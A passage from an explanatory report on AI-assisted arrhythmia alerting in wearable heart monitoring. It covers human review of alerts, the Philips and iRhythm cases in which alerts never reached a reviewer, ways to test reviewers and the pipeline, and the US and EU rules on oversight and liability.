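| Estimated probability | Flags | Real arrhythmias | What happens | True alerts released | False alerts released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% (average 2%) | 500 | 10 | Discarded unread | 0 | 0 |
| 10% to 95% (average 40%) | 300 | 120 | Reviewed | 114 | 18 |
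| Above 95% (average 97%) | 200 | 194 | Released unread | 194 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 324 | | 308 | 24 |

If the reviewer read all 1,000 flags, the service would release the same 308 true alerts but 68 false ones. Routing therefore releases fewer false alerts, and it cuts the reviewer's reading from 33 hours a week to 10, at two minutes per flag.

This result is too good to expect in practice, because the example assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on difficult strips as on easy ones, and the uncertain group contains the difficult ones. If the reviewer approved only 85% of true flags in that group and 25% of false ones, the service would release 296 true alerts and 51 false ones. A reviewer who sees only ambiguous strips may also tire faster and lose their sense of what a clear one looks like.

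The probabilities also have to be right. If 6% of the discarded flags were real instead of 2%, the service would miss 30 arrhythmias a week from that group instead of 10, and the released alerts would not show the error. Someone should therefore read a random sample of the discards. In a sample of 400, a reader who made no mistakes would find about eight real arrhythmias if the rate was 2% and 24 if it was 6%, a difference large enough to notice within a few weeks.

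The thresholds should depend on the rhythm, as they do for sending an alert. For sustained ventricular tachycardia, the threshold for sending an alert was about 2% in the earlier example, so a service shouldn't discard even the least likely group of recordings without having a person read them.

*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a system with several possible outcomes for an alert. The system is meant to process alerts from existing home-monitoring services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Six modules each check for one kind of explanation for an alert, such as a loose sensor, exercise or a chronic lung disease. A final module combines their results and either suppresses the alert or sends it to clinical staff. The evaluation also included an "indeterminate" result, which would request human review without escalating the alert.

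The published test used computer-generated readings of heart rate and blood oxygen, with no ECGs or real patients. All 98 simulated cases were false alerts by design. The system suppressed 82 (83.7%) and escalated 16. Because there were no true alerts, the test could not measure sensitivity, and a program that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. Misro and colleagues acknowledge that they generated the cases from the same categories of false alert that the system was built to recognise.

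The system never used the "indeterminate" result, because the final module always makes a choice. Misro and colleagues present this as an advantage that spares staff from unresolved cases. But it also prevents the system from routing cases for review by uncertainty, and the results suggest where such routing would have been useful. Of the 16 errors, 15 came from the 41 cases in which more than one module applied to the alert or the modules' answers conflicted, and one came from the other 57 cases.

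Disagreement between modules therefore looks like a good signal of uncertainty. Sending all 41 of those cases to a person would have increased the number of alerts staff had to read from 16 to 42. A person could then catch a real emergency that the system was about to suppress, but a test with only false alerts can't measure that benefit.

No independent replication of Veritas-RPM appears to have been published. One would be difficult because the developers released the code with placeholders for the clinical rules, which are proprietary. The release notes restrict the software to research and education and state that it is not a certified medical device. Kim (2026) compares a system called Sentinel with six clinicians. Sentinel is separate from Veritas-RPM, although one Veritas-RPM component has a similar name.

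The Veritas-RPM paper has three authors, two of whom are affiliated with YouDiagnose, the company developing the system. The next planned test will use 200 real NHS cases, and its main measure of success will be at least 40% fewer false escalations than a single language model produces. The system could meet that target by suppressing more alerts of every kind, so the test should also include real emergencies and count how many the system suppresses.

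## Alerts that never reached a reviewer

The FDA has documented cases at Philips and iRhythm in which alerts were accidentally lost between the patient's device and the technician's screen. These losses are separate from those caused by a filter, which discards recordings by design and whose makers can measure how many real arrhythmias it loses.

### Philips: events that bypassed the technicians

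In Philips' telemetry service, wearable devices send ECG events to a program called the Monitoring Service Application, which analyses them and routes them to technicians. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), the program ran with a step called Secondary Analysis switched off, so it failed to route some of the events it received between July 2022 and July 2024, and no technician reviewed them.

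According to FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some of these events met the criteria for notifying the physician, including atrial fibrillation, pauses, supraventricular and ventricular tachycardia, and second- and third-degree atrioventricular block. The algorithm had already identified these rhythms, so the failure occurred between detection and human review.

The FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category, because the fault could lead to serious injury or death. The recall was a correction to the service, so nobody had to return a device. Philips wrote to its customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended.

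The FDA lists the cause as "use error", while Philips (2025) calls it a "software configuration issue". Both descriptions would fit an employee choosing a wrong setting, but neither organisation explains who switched the step off or why. The FDA can revise the stated cause until it closes the recall. The recall record lists a single copy of the software in use, which would explain how one setting could affect patients across the country. It also lists 41,282 customers and an affected quantity of about 130,000, but does not specify whether the 130,000 are patients or prescriptions. Neither organisation has published the number of events that technicians never saw.

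The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. The reports do not prove that the missing reviews caused the harm. A patient whose atrial fibrillation went unreported might have had a stroke anyway, and the public notice does not describe individual cases. The count could also be too low, because a physician who never received an event had little reason to link a later illness to the monitoring. Dividing 109 by 130,000 would therefore not give a meaningful injury rate.

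Philips offered to reprocess the affected recordings. Physicians had to log in to a website and choose all, some or none of their patients. For each patient chosen, the company would post either a report of the changes or a notice that nothing had changed. Philips does not contact the patients. Urgent events that it finds this way appear only in the posted report, and it does not send them through its normal notification channels.

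A ventricular tachycardia from two years ago is rarely an emergency today, so leaving out the phone call is less of a concern. But a patient with intermittent complete heart block may still need a pacemaker, and their recording will not be reprocessed if the practice ignores the letter. Reprocessing every affected recording unless the physician declined would have been safer.

Philips says it found the problem itself by monitoring products in use, and that the service now works normally. It doesn't explain why this took two years.

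### iRhythm: a limit on transmissions

Besides its limit of 500 automatic alerts, the Zio AT had a limit of 100 events that the patient marked by pressing the button. Over 14 days, 500 events is one every 40 minutes. A patient whose patch detected an event every 10 minutes would reach the automatic limit in three and a half days and have no automatic alerts for the remaining ten and a half. The automatic limit therefore mainly affects patients with very frequent arrhythmias or noisy recordings, since the patch presumably counts false detections too. Hundreds of harmless episodes could use up the alerts before a dangerous one began.

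FDA inspectors visited iRhythm's factory in Cypress, California, in July and August 2022. They found that the company had received 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that were serious enough to require a call to the physician but went unreported to the physician during monitoring because of the limit (FDA (2022)). The episodes included ventricular tachycardia, pauses and complete heart block.

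An October 2021 complaint concerned a patient who died while wearing the patch. The recording showed ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation, followed by pauses and asystole. The physician had asked to be notified of such events "Immediately", but heard about them eight days later. In another case, a patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of sustained ventricular tachycardia, and the customer complained that the report came a week later.

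The inspectors described the Zio AT as a contributing factor in the death. But they recorded these findings on a Form 483, which lists inspectors' observations and is not a final FDA determination. It is also unclear whether a prompt call would have saved the patient. Ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes, so a call would probably have helped only if it came during an earlier, less dangerous rhythm. The 32-minute tachycardia left more time to act.

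The true number of cases is probably higher than the 28 complaints. To complain, a customer had to notice a serious event in the final report and realise that nobody had called about it earlier. iRhythm's customers could do this because the patch stored the full recording, so the missed events appeared in the final report. At Philips, the events could be missing from the reports too, which may be one reason the fault lasted so long.

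In May 2023, the FDA followed the inspection with a warning letter citing violations. The letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), lists two deaths among the complaints about the limit. iRhythm learned of both on 25 October 2021 and had 30 days to report them, but the FDA did not receive the reports until September and December 2022.

The letter also objects to iRhythm's marketing. The FDA had cleared the device for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, but the company advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients". A physician who believed the advertisement could reasonably have found a week without a call reassuring.

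### Recordings held for missing paperwork

A second problem at iRhythm affected patients whose online registration was incomplete. Their patches recorded and transmitted as usual, but nobody at the company could read the data. The inspectors confirmed 39 examples. In some, the physician had requested immediate notification of life-threatening rhythms. In others, iRhythm had the patient's information and was waiting only for billing or insurance details.

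The FDA found that iRhythm had known about these held recordings since at least 2017. The company replied that it needed the registration details to meet requirements related to Medicare billing. The FDA answered that this did not address the problem, because a device cannot serve its purpose if nobody can analyse its data. The FDA also found that iRhythm had miscalculated the probability of injury and so rated the risk as low, when it would have been medium under the company's own rules.

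On 1 September 2022, iRhythm began a recall to tell physicians that monitoring cannot start until registration is complete. The notice helps physicians who read it, but an unregistered patch may still seem to be working to the patient at home.

The inspectors raised a third possible cause of lost alerts. iRhythm reused circuit boards from returned gateways without checking that it had erased the previous patient's data, and the inspectors feared that leftover data could use up part of the next patient's allowance. The company later concluded from tests that the boards would not retain the heartbeat data used to detect arrhythmias. It also stopped reusing boards until it corrected the process, and the FDA said its response appeared adequate.

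### The dispute over the limit and its aftermath

iRhythm maintained that the transmission limit was "a design limitation and not a nonconformance", meaning that the device was working as intended, and that it would add no visual cues. The FDA replied that patients were supposed to reach the limit only in rare cases. Once they reached it more often than expected, the device no longer conformed to its design.

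The FDA's answer is more convincing. The limit may be an acceptable compromise if it affects one patient in 100,000, but it is a safety problem if it often affects the patients with the most arrhythmias. The published documents do not give the share of patients who reached it.

iRhythm and the FDA also disagreed about warnings. The physician's report showed a small alert when the device was near or at its limit, with no explanation of what the alert meant or what to do. iRhythm pointed out that it notified physicians as the limit approached and offered a replacement patch. The FDA considered this inadequate because physicians need to know about the limit before they rely on the device. iRhythm proposed mailing the patient a new device if it could not reach the physician, but the FDA objected that the patient would still not know about the limit or what to do with the new device.

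Patients could not discover the problem themselves. According to their manual, the patch and gateway do not flash or make noise when working normally, and they did not do so at the limit either.

The FDA cleared the Zio AT twice in October 2024. The first clearance, on 21 October, covered changes that iRhythm had already made to the device, including some that the warning letter had cited as needing clearance. The second, on 30 October, covered new design features and labelling that iRhythm (2024) said were intended to address the concerns in the letter and would be available in 2025. iRhythm's product information now mentions the limit and warns that late registration delays notifications.

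The public summary of the second clearance describes laboratory tests but no clinical testing (FDA (2024)). It doesn't mention the transmission limit, so it is unclear whether the new version has a higher limit, a better warning or both. The FDA's clearance letters also state that clearance is not a finding that a device complies with the agency's other requirements, so the clearances did not resolve the issues in the warning letter.

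In September 2024, BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Irhythm Technologies Inc.'* reported that FDA inspections of two iRhythm sites had again found problems with corrective action. It also reported a disagreement over whether skin irritation from the patch should have been reported to the agency. By late 2025, iRhythm had told investors that it had carried out its remediation plan and was undergoing an independent audit, according to *iRhythm at Wolfe Research*, a summary of a conference appearance. The company had also applied for clearance of a successor device, which it hoped to launch in late 2026.

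The FDA normally posts a close-out notice once it is satisfied with a company's corrections. Its page for the warning letter still had no such notice in June 2026, and no close-out appears to have been announced since. The agency can take a long time to verify corrections, so the missing notice doesn't mean that the original faults persist.

### Why the reviewers' figures look normal

A reviewer cannot notice an alert that never enters the queue. The usual measures of a reviewer's work are based only on alerts in the queue, so they don't change when other alerts fail to reach it.

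Suppose that the service in the earlier worked example loses a random 10% of its flags before they reach the reviewer, who is as accurate as before:

| Measure | All flags arrive | 10% of flags lost |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the queue | 686 | 617 |
| Share of queued flags examined | 100% | 100% |
| Share of examined flags approved | 34% | 34% |
| PPV of released alerts | 79% | 79% |
| Average time from queue to decision | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
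| Arrhythmias reported, out of 200 | 186 | 168 |

Apart from the number of arrhythmias reported, the only quality measure that changes is the delay, which gets shorter. The reviewer was close to full capacity, so losing a tenth of the work cuts the average wait by two thirds. A manager might well take this as a sign that the staff are doing better. In practice, nobody knows how many of the 200 arrhythmias the service has missed, so a monthly report would not include the last row of the table.

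Alerts may not be lost at random. If a fault removed only alerts for pauses, the mix of rhythms in the queue would change. An attentive technician might notice that pauses were missing, but technicians read strips from many patients and don't know how many pauses to expect on a given night.

A company can also describe its review process accurately without revealing that some alerts never reached a reviewer. Philips says that its technicians review every report, which could be true even if some events never made it into a report. Similarly, a service can report a 100% verification rate if it divides the number of alerts reviewed by the number in the queue. It should divide by the number its devices detected.

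Planting known false and true strips in the review queue, as suggested earlier for testing reviewers, wouldn't help find the missing alerts either, because those strips would bypass the step where the real ones disappeared.

### Checks for lost alerts

The FDA's objections to iRhythm directly support adding a warning for when a device reaches its limit. The other checks described here are inferences from how the two failures happened, not FDA recommendations.

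At each stage, the number of events coming in should equal the number going out, plus any the software deliberately discarded and any still waiting. If the server receives 686 flags, discards none and has none waiting, but only 617 reach the technicians' queue, 69 are missing. Comparing these counts daily would probably have exposed the Philips fault within days. The software needs to record why it discards each event, because otherwise staff may assume the missing events were noise.

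Missing alerts are harder to count between the patch and the server, because the server has no record of events that never arrived. If the patch numbered its events, a server that received numbers 41, 42 and 45 could detect that two were missing. Numbering would not reveal that a patch had stopped sending events for good after number 500. To find those failures, the company can wait until the patch comes back, list every event in the full recording that met the notification criteria, and check whether anyone called the physician in time. This check comes too late for that patient, but it would let the company find the pattern in a few weeks without depending on complaints.

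**Test events.** The service can register a fictitious patient, play a recorded arrhythmia into a real patch and check that this results in the right call. The staff who would receive the call need to know about the test so that nobody sends an ambulance. If the service loses a random 10% of events, 29 tests give a 95% chance that at least one will fail. If it loses 1%, it takes 299 tests to reach the same chance.

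The tests also have to include unusual cases. A fictitious patient with a complete registration and three arrhythmias would not have revealed either fault in iRhythm's system. Finding them required one test with more than 500 events and another with missing insurance details. Repeating the tests after every change to the software or its settings would be especially useful, because such a change may have caused the Philips fault.

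A lack of alerts can mean that the patient is well or that the system has failed. Someone who averages two events a day will, by chance, have none on about one day in seven, so most alarms triggered by a day without alerts would be false. It is better for the device to send regular messages confirming that it is working, and for the service to raise an alarm when they stop. The messages should also confirm that the device can still send alerts, because a patch that has reached its alert limit may otherwise appear to be working.

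iRhythm already had something similar. Its system created a ticket automatically when a gateway had been out of contact for four or 24 hours in a row. But the company did not evaluate these tickets as possible complaints, because it did not consider them a problem (FDA). It later changed its procedures and agreed to review the old tickets. An alarm for silence can cause alert fatigue like any other, especially if most silent gateways are just in another room, so a named person has to be responsible for following it up.

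None of this would have caught the Philips fault, because the devices were in contact and their events were arriving. An alarm on the total number of events in the queue might have caught it. A service with 686 flags a day would get about 4,800 a week, and if flags arrived independently, the weekly total would typically vary by only about 70. A 10% loss would remove about 480, far more than that. Real totals vary more, because a few patients send a large share of the alerts. And if a loss began on the same day as a new filter, it could easily be mistaken for a sign that the filter was working.

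A light on the gateway or a text message could show the patient that the device has reached its limit and what to do next. The physician needs the same information.

The warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. If a patient has an event every 10 minutes, a warning after 400 events leaves less than 17 hours, too little time to post a new patch. A warning based on how quickly the patient is using up the allowance could come on the first or second day. The manufacturer could also reserve the last 100 transmissions for ventricular tachycardia, long pauses and complete heart block, so that repeated atrial fibrillation could not use them up. This would depend on the patch classifying rhythms correctly, and noisy recordings that resembled ventricular tachycardia could still exhaust the reserve.

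## Testing an approval step and the rules that apply to it

A service can check whether its alerts reach a reviewer by counting events at each stage. It also needs to know whether the reviewer's decisions improve on the software's, and whether patients are better off as a result. It can test both in three stages, starting with the least risky for patients.

### Three stages of testing

In silent running, the software analyses live recordings but nobody acts on its output, and patients receive their usual monitoring. Cardiologists later read the flagged events and a sample of the unflagged recordings. This shows how many alerts to expect, when they arrive and how many are wrong. The investigators must decide in advance how to respond to a dangerous arrhythmia that the usual monitoring missed, because they can't withhold the finding until the study ends.

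Reviewers can also take part in silent running, but they may behave differently when their decisions have no consequences. Johnson and colleagues note that their own expert panels may have been more or less careful with research strips than with patients.

The second stage compares the AI alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same recordings. When working alone, reviewers have to search the recordings without the AI's flags, because the flags would otherwise determine what they read. Each reviewer can read half the recordings with the AI and half without, then swap the halves some weeks later.

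The approval step is working if the AI and reviewer together release far fewer false alerts than the AI alone and lose few true ones. If the results are almost identical with and without the reviewer, the reviewer mostly adds delay.

The investigators also have to define a correct finding before they start, because a looser definition makes everyone look more accurate. Johnson and colleagues required at least 80% overlap with the panel's reading for sustained fast rhythms and 90% for pauses and asystole. For complete atrioventricular block, a finding counted as correct if the block appeared anywhere in the strip.

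In the third stage, investigators randomise patients to approved alerts or direct release and follow their outcomes. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* explains that accuracy studies are not enough because an accurate tool doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. None of the trials described here compared human approval with direct release in this way, so there is no trial evidence yet on which is better for patients.

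A trial comparing two approval arrangements would have to be very large to detect a difference in stroke rates. If 1% of patients had a stroke within a year under one arrangement and 0.8% under the other, the trial would need about 70,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could compare unnecessary tests, anxiety or the time to treatment. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, AI alerts for heart attacks cut the time between hospital arrival and reopening of the blocked artery from 96 minutes to 82.

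The analysis should include everyone the investigators randomised. The same review describes an English trial in which software selected people for atrial fibrillation tests. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related arrhythmia in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the software group and 4.93% of those receiving routine care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure was 9.41% among those in the software group who had the tests, but it can't safely be compared with the routine-care figure because people who turn up for a test may differ from those who don't.

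### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end sensitivity | How many true events reach someone in time to matter | Where the others were lost |
| False alerts per patient-day | How many false alarms a clinic should expect | How many true events the service missed |
| Time from event to notification | Whether alerts arrive while they are still useful | Whether anyone acted on them |
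| Verification rate | How many alerts a person examined | How carefully they did so |
| Correct and incorrect overrides | Whether the reviewer's changes help or harm | Events that the software never flagged |
| Reading time | How many staff the service needs | Whether the decisions were right |

End-to-end sensitivity is the most important of these and the hardest to measure, because someone has to find all the true events. This is possible with a patch that stores the full recording, but not with a watch that samples the pulse every two hours. The service should also count how many true events remain after each stage. Suppose that out of 100 true events, the software flags 98, the queue receives 93, the reviewer approves 88 and the physician's office learns of 70 in time. The end-to-end sensitivity is 70%, and the biggest loss comes after review.

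The number of false alerts per patient-day is a better measure than specificity for continuous monitoring, because a two-week recording has no natural number of "normal cases" to count. But a few patients produce most of the false alerts, and an average rate doesn't show this. The rate also falls if reviewers dismiss every alert, so it means little without sensitivity.

Delays are easy to understate because an alert that never arrives has no delivery time. If 90 of 100 alerts arrive within ten minutes and the other ten never arrive, the average delay of those delivered is still under ten minutes. A better measure is the share of all true alerts that met the deadline, with missing alerts counted as failures.

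An override rate is ambiguous until someone establishes which overrides were right. Asking reviewers to explain their overrides can help. In the trial described in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, software looked for signs of a weak heart in ECGs and emailed clinicians to suggest an ultrasound scan. Clinicians received reminders if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for not ordering it. A written reason distinguishes a considered rejection from a forgotten email, but agreeing is the quickest way to stop the reminders.

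### Hidden test cases

The most direct way to test reviewers at work is to mix flags with known answers into their queue. The service takes old ECG strips whose diagnosis a panel has settled, replaces the patients' details and gives each strip a plausible date. Reviewers should know that the service does this, but not which strips are tests. The software must intercept any test flag that a reviewer approves before it reaches a physician.

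The tests need to include both true and false flags. Suppose that a service hides 100 of each, and that reviewers who read a strip approve 95% of true flags and 10% of false ones, as in the earlier examples:

| What the reviewer does | True test flags approved | False test flags approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every strip | 95 | 10 |
| Approves half unread | 98 | 55 |
| Dismisses half unread | 48 | 5 |

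The service can use the false flags to detect reviewers who approve alerts without checking them, but it needs the true ones to detect reviewers who dismiss alerts the same way. If it planted only false flags, the reviewer who dismisses half the queue would look like the best of the three.

Some strips should contain a real arrhythmia with the wrong label, such as a ventricular tachycardia that the software calls supraventricular. A reviewer who reads only the label will approve it, and the patient's physician will treat the arrhythmia as less urgent than it is. The test should also include normal and unreadable strips. Johnson and colleagues added both to the strips they gave their expert panels, so that the experts could not assume every strip contained an arrhythmia.

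Gathering enough results takes time. If one flag in 50 is a test and a reviewer reads 200 flags per shift, collecting 200 test results takes 50 shifts. More frequent tests would speed this up but take time away from real patients. They would also be easier to recognise, as would tests that reuse a memorable strip.

### Finding what the software missed

Hidden flags can't reveal arrhythmias that the software overlooked, so someone also has to read a sample of recordings that it did not flag.

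Software that misses no arrhythmias in testing may still miss some in use. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate upper 95% bound on the miss rate. If software catches the arrhythmia in all 300 test cases, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a miss. The cases also have to come from different patients, since 300 strips from ten people provide much less information.

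In that calculation, every test case contains an arrhythmia. Most unflagged recordings don't, so a sample of them provides much weaker evidence about sensitivity. In the worked example, the software left 9,314 recordings unflagged, and four of them contained an arrhythmia. If cardiologists read 300 of these recordings and found no arrhythmias, up to 1% of the 9,314 could still contain one, or about 93 recordings. Software that caught 196 arrhythmias and missed 93 would have a sensitivity of 68%, below the true 98%. Cardiologists would have to read about 2,800 recordings without finding an arrhythmia to lower that upper limit from 93 to ten.

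Reading short random strips from long recordings will almost never catch a brief episode, because two minutes is only about one ten-thousandth of a two-week recording. A service could instead run a second algorithm with a very low alert threshold and have people read what it flags, along with any tracing from a time when the patient reported symptoms. The service should still have people read a few whole recordings chosen at random, because both algorithms can miss the same events.

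### A randomised trial of AI alerts in hospital

The best evidence that AI alerts based on ECGs can save lives comes from Taiwan. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying. They individually randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians, all from emergency or internal medicine departments at two hospitals. For patients in the intervention group, physicians received an AI report, with a warning if the risk score was above the 95th percentile. About 10% of emergency and ward patients exceeded that level, because they were sicker than the population used to set it.

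Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69. Those patients received more intensive care when their physicians got the alert.

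The result is encouraging but uncertain, because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. A trial of this size would miss a difference this small more than a third of the time, and trials that succeed under those conditions tend to overestimate the benefit. Among high-risk patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the confidence interval runs from a 44% to a 99% reduction. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. Many of these researchers could also profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

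The same physicians may have treated patients in both groups. If the alerts made them more watchful with everyone, the trial would understate the benefit.

The trial differs from wearable monitoring in almost every way that matters for an approval step. The model predicted death rather than identifying a heart rhythm, and the patients were in hospital, where staff could examine them within minutes. Alerts went directly to the physician without a reviewer in between, and the control group had no alerts. The trial supports sending useful warnings to a physician who can act on them, but it doesn't show whether someone should have checked the warnings first.

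Other hospital alerts have had less effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of AI alerts for a weak heart in hospital inpatients. Mortality was 4.3% with the alerts and 4.5% without them (hazard ratio 1.00). Physicians ordered a heart ultrasound for 17.1% of patients with the alerts and 17.3% without them, so the alerts seem to have made little difference to what physicians did.

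### Monitoring after launch

Test results become out of date when the software, the patients or the staff change. In its warning letter to iRhythm, the FDA objected that the company had changed an algorithm in the Zio AT in 2019 without a new clearance. The company maintained that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA answered that the change could cause missed or incorrect detections, and that the company needed patient data to show that the device performed as well as before.

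Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, propose giving physicians a central role in this later monitoring. Automated checks would track the model's accuracy, the quality of the incoming data and any drift from its training data. Dashboards would show the results to technical staff and clinicians. Physicians would report errors and usability problems as part of their normal work, and developers would use these reports to improve the model. The proposal also includes collecting complaints from public websites and social media.

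Physicians can notice some problems that an accuracy figure doesn't show, such as a model that repeatedly mistakes one patient's pacemaker for an arrhythmia. But the article is a commentary with no data, and it overestimates what physicians can see. A physician who receives only approved alerts can learn which ones were false, but not which true ones the software or a technician rejected. Physicians influenced by the label will also confirm some mistakes instead of reporting them. Their feedback is useful, but it can't replace hidden test cases or a sample of unflagged recordings. Reporting also has to be quick, or busy physicians won't do it.

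### What the rules require of the reviewer

The main US and EU rules involve a person in different ways, and none sets a minimum accuracy for that person:

| Rule | Person present | Person able to intervene | Review shown to be effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance for iRhythm's telemetry | Yes, to make the diagnosis | Yes, by making a different diagnosis | No |
| FDA exemption for decision-support software | Yes, as the user | Yes, by judging the basis of the advice | Sometimes, through usability tests |
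| Medicare payment for mobile telemetry | Yes, at the monitoring centre | Partly, by analysing and reporting events | No |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes, to oversee the system | Yes | The design must allow effective oversight, but no error rate is set |

### US clearance and decision-support software

The FDA cleared iRhythm's telemetry system under the name Zio QX. Under the clearance, the intended user reviews the reports "to render a diagnosis based on clinical judgment and experience". This makes a clinician responsible for the diagnosis, but it does not require that clinician to approve each alert before anyone else is told about it. It also does not require the company to show that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

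Some software that advises clinicians needs no clearance at all, because US law doesn't count it as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's non-binding guidance on this exemption. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record.
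3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Arrhythmia software fails the first condition because it analyses an ECG, and adding an approval step doesn't change this. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that looks at only five intervals between heartbeats from a Holter recording and recommends follow-up tests for a possible irregularity. Software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a Holter report and ranks the treatment options can qualify for the exemption if it meets the other conditions, but software that advises patients directly can't qualify.

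The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. A correction on 29 January removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition. The FDA now deals with urgency mainly under the fourth condition, reasoning that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. An alarm for a life-threatening condition therefore remains a device even if a clinician receives it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the revision as helpful in places but not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

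The guidance does not define "time-critical" in minutes or hours, but its examples suggest a broad meaning. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary medical information may avoid enforcement, but it would not if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

The FDA also argues that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this, which is weak support. The Brno experiment couldn't test the claim because the trainees had as much time as they wanted. But the FDA's conclusion is sensible even without strong evidence about bias. A reviewer with seconds to decide can't check much, so the software itself needs to be good.

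### Medicare and attended monitoring

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for mobile cardiac telemetry as an attended service, which means that people at a surveillance centre have to receive and analyse the transmissions. The companies that run these centres often bill as independent diagnostic testing facilities, which must have suitably licensed or certified technicians and a supervising physician who oversees the quality of the tests. The physician doesn't have to approve each alert.

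These rules ensure that qualified people are on duty, but not that they read every strip carefully. They could also hinder the AI-only reporting that Johnson and colleagues propose, because a service without technicians might no longer count as attended. Payment rules can conflict with the purpose of monitoring, as when iRhythm held back recordings because registrations were incomplete.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

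Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires makers of systems classed as high-risk under the Act to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article specifically states that they should be aware of automation bias.

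Article 14 requires effective oversight, which is more than having someone present, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output before release. For a wearable monitor, a screen that offers only an "approve" button would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. A screen that displays the tracing and lets the reviewer reject the label would come much closer to meeting it, even if most reviewers never used the option. The article doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness, but a maker could use the comparison of AI alone and AI with a reviewer as evidence.

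The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the new date for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. This date applies to devices that need an assessment by an independent body under EU device law, a group that probably includes most arrhythmia software.

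The amendment also limits some of the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details. Until then, makers can't be sure how much Article 14 will add to what device law already requires.

### Who is liable for a wrong decision

If software wrongly labels a tracing as atrial fibrillation, a technician approves the label, and a physician prescribes an anticoagulant that causes serious bleeding, lawyers could argue that the physician, the manufacturer or the monitoring company is responsible. A court might divide the blame.

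The case against the physician is that they made the final decision. Under ordinary malpractice law, a court would ask whether a competent physician would have looked at the tracing and noticed the mistake. Siontis and colleagues likewise expect physicians to remain responsible for their patients' care. Holding physicians responsible gives them a reason to check alerts, but it is unfair if they had no access to the tracing or no realistic chance to read it. It may also lead them to order tests mainly to protect themselves.

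A manufacturer can respond that it sold a diagnostic aid and that a trained person made the final decision. That defence is weaker if the software was defective or the company failed to explain its limits. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability explicitly treats software as a product, which makes claims of this kind easier to bring. The FDA's reasoning in its letter to iRhythm is also relevant, although the letter was not about compensation. The agency treated the reports as part of the device, even though a clinician makes the diagnosis from them, and faulted the company for not explaining the transmission limit to physicians.

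The monitoring company or hospital chooses how many strips a technician reads per shift, which alerts reach the queue and whether approving takes one click. If the technician had 20 seconds per strip, blaming only the technician would not fix the cause. It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented: the manufacturer for faults in the software and its instructions, the company for its staffing and screens, and the physician for decisions made with enough time and information.

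In such a case, a log from the approval step showing that the technician approved the strip one second after it appeared would hurt the technician's defence. If the log showed equally quick approvals for most strips that night, it would also hurt the company's defence.
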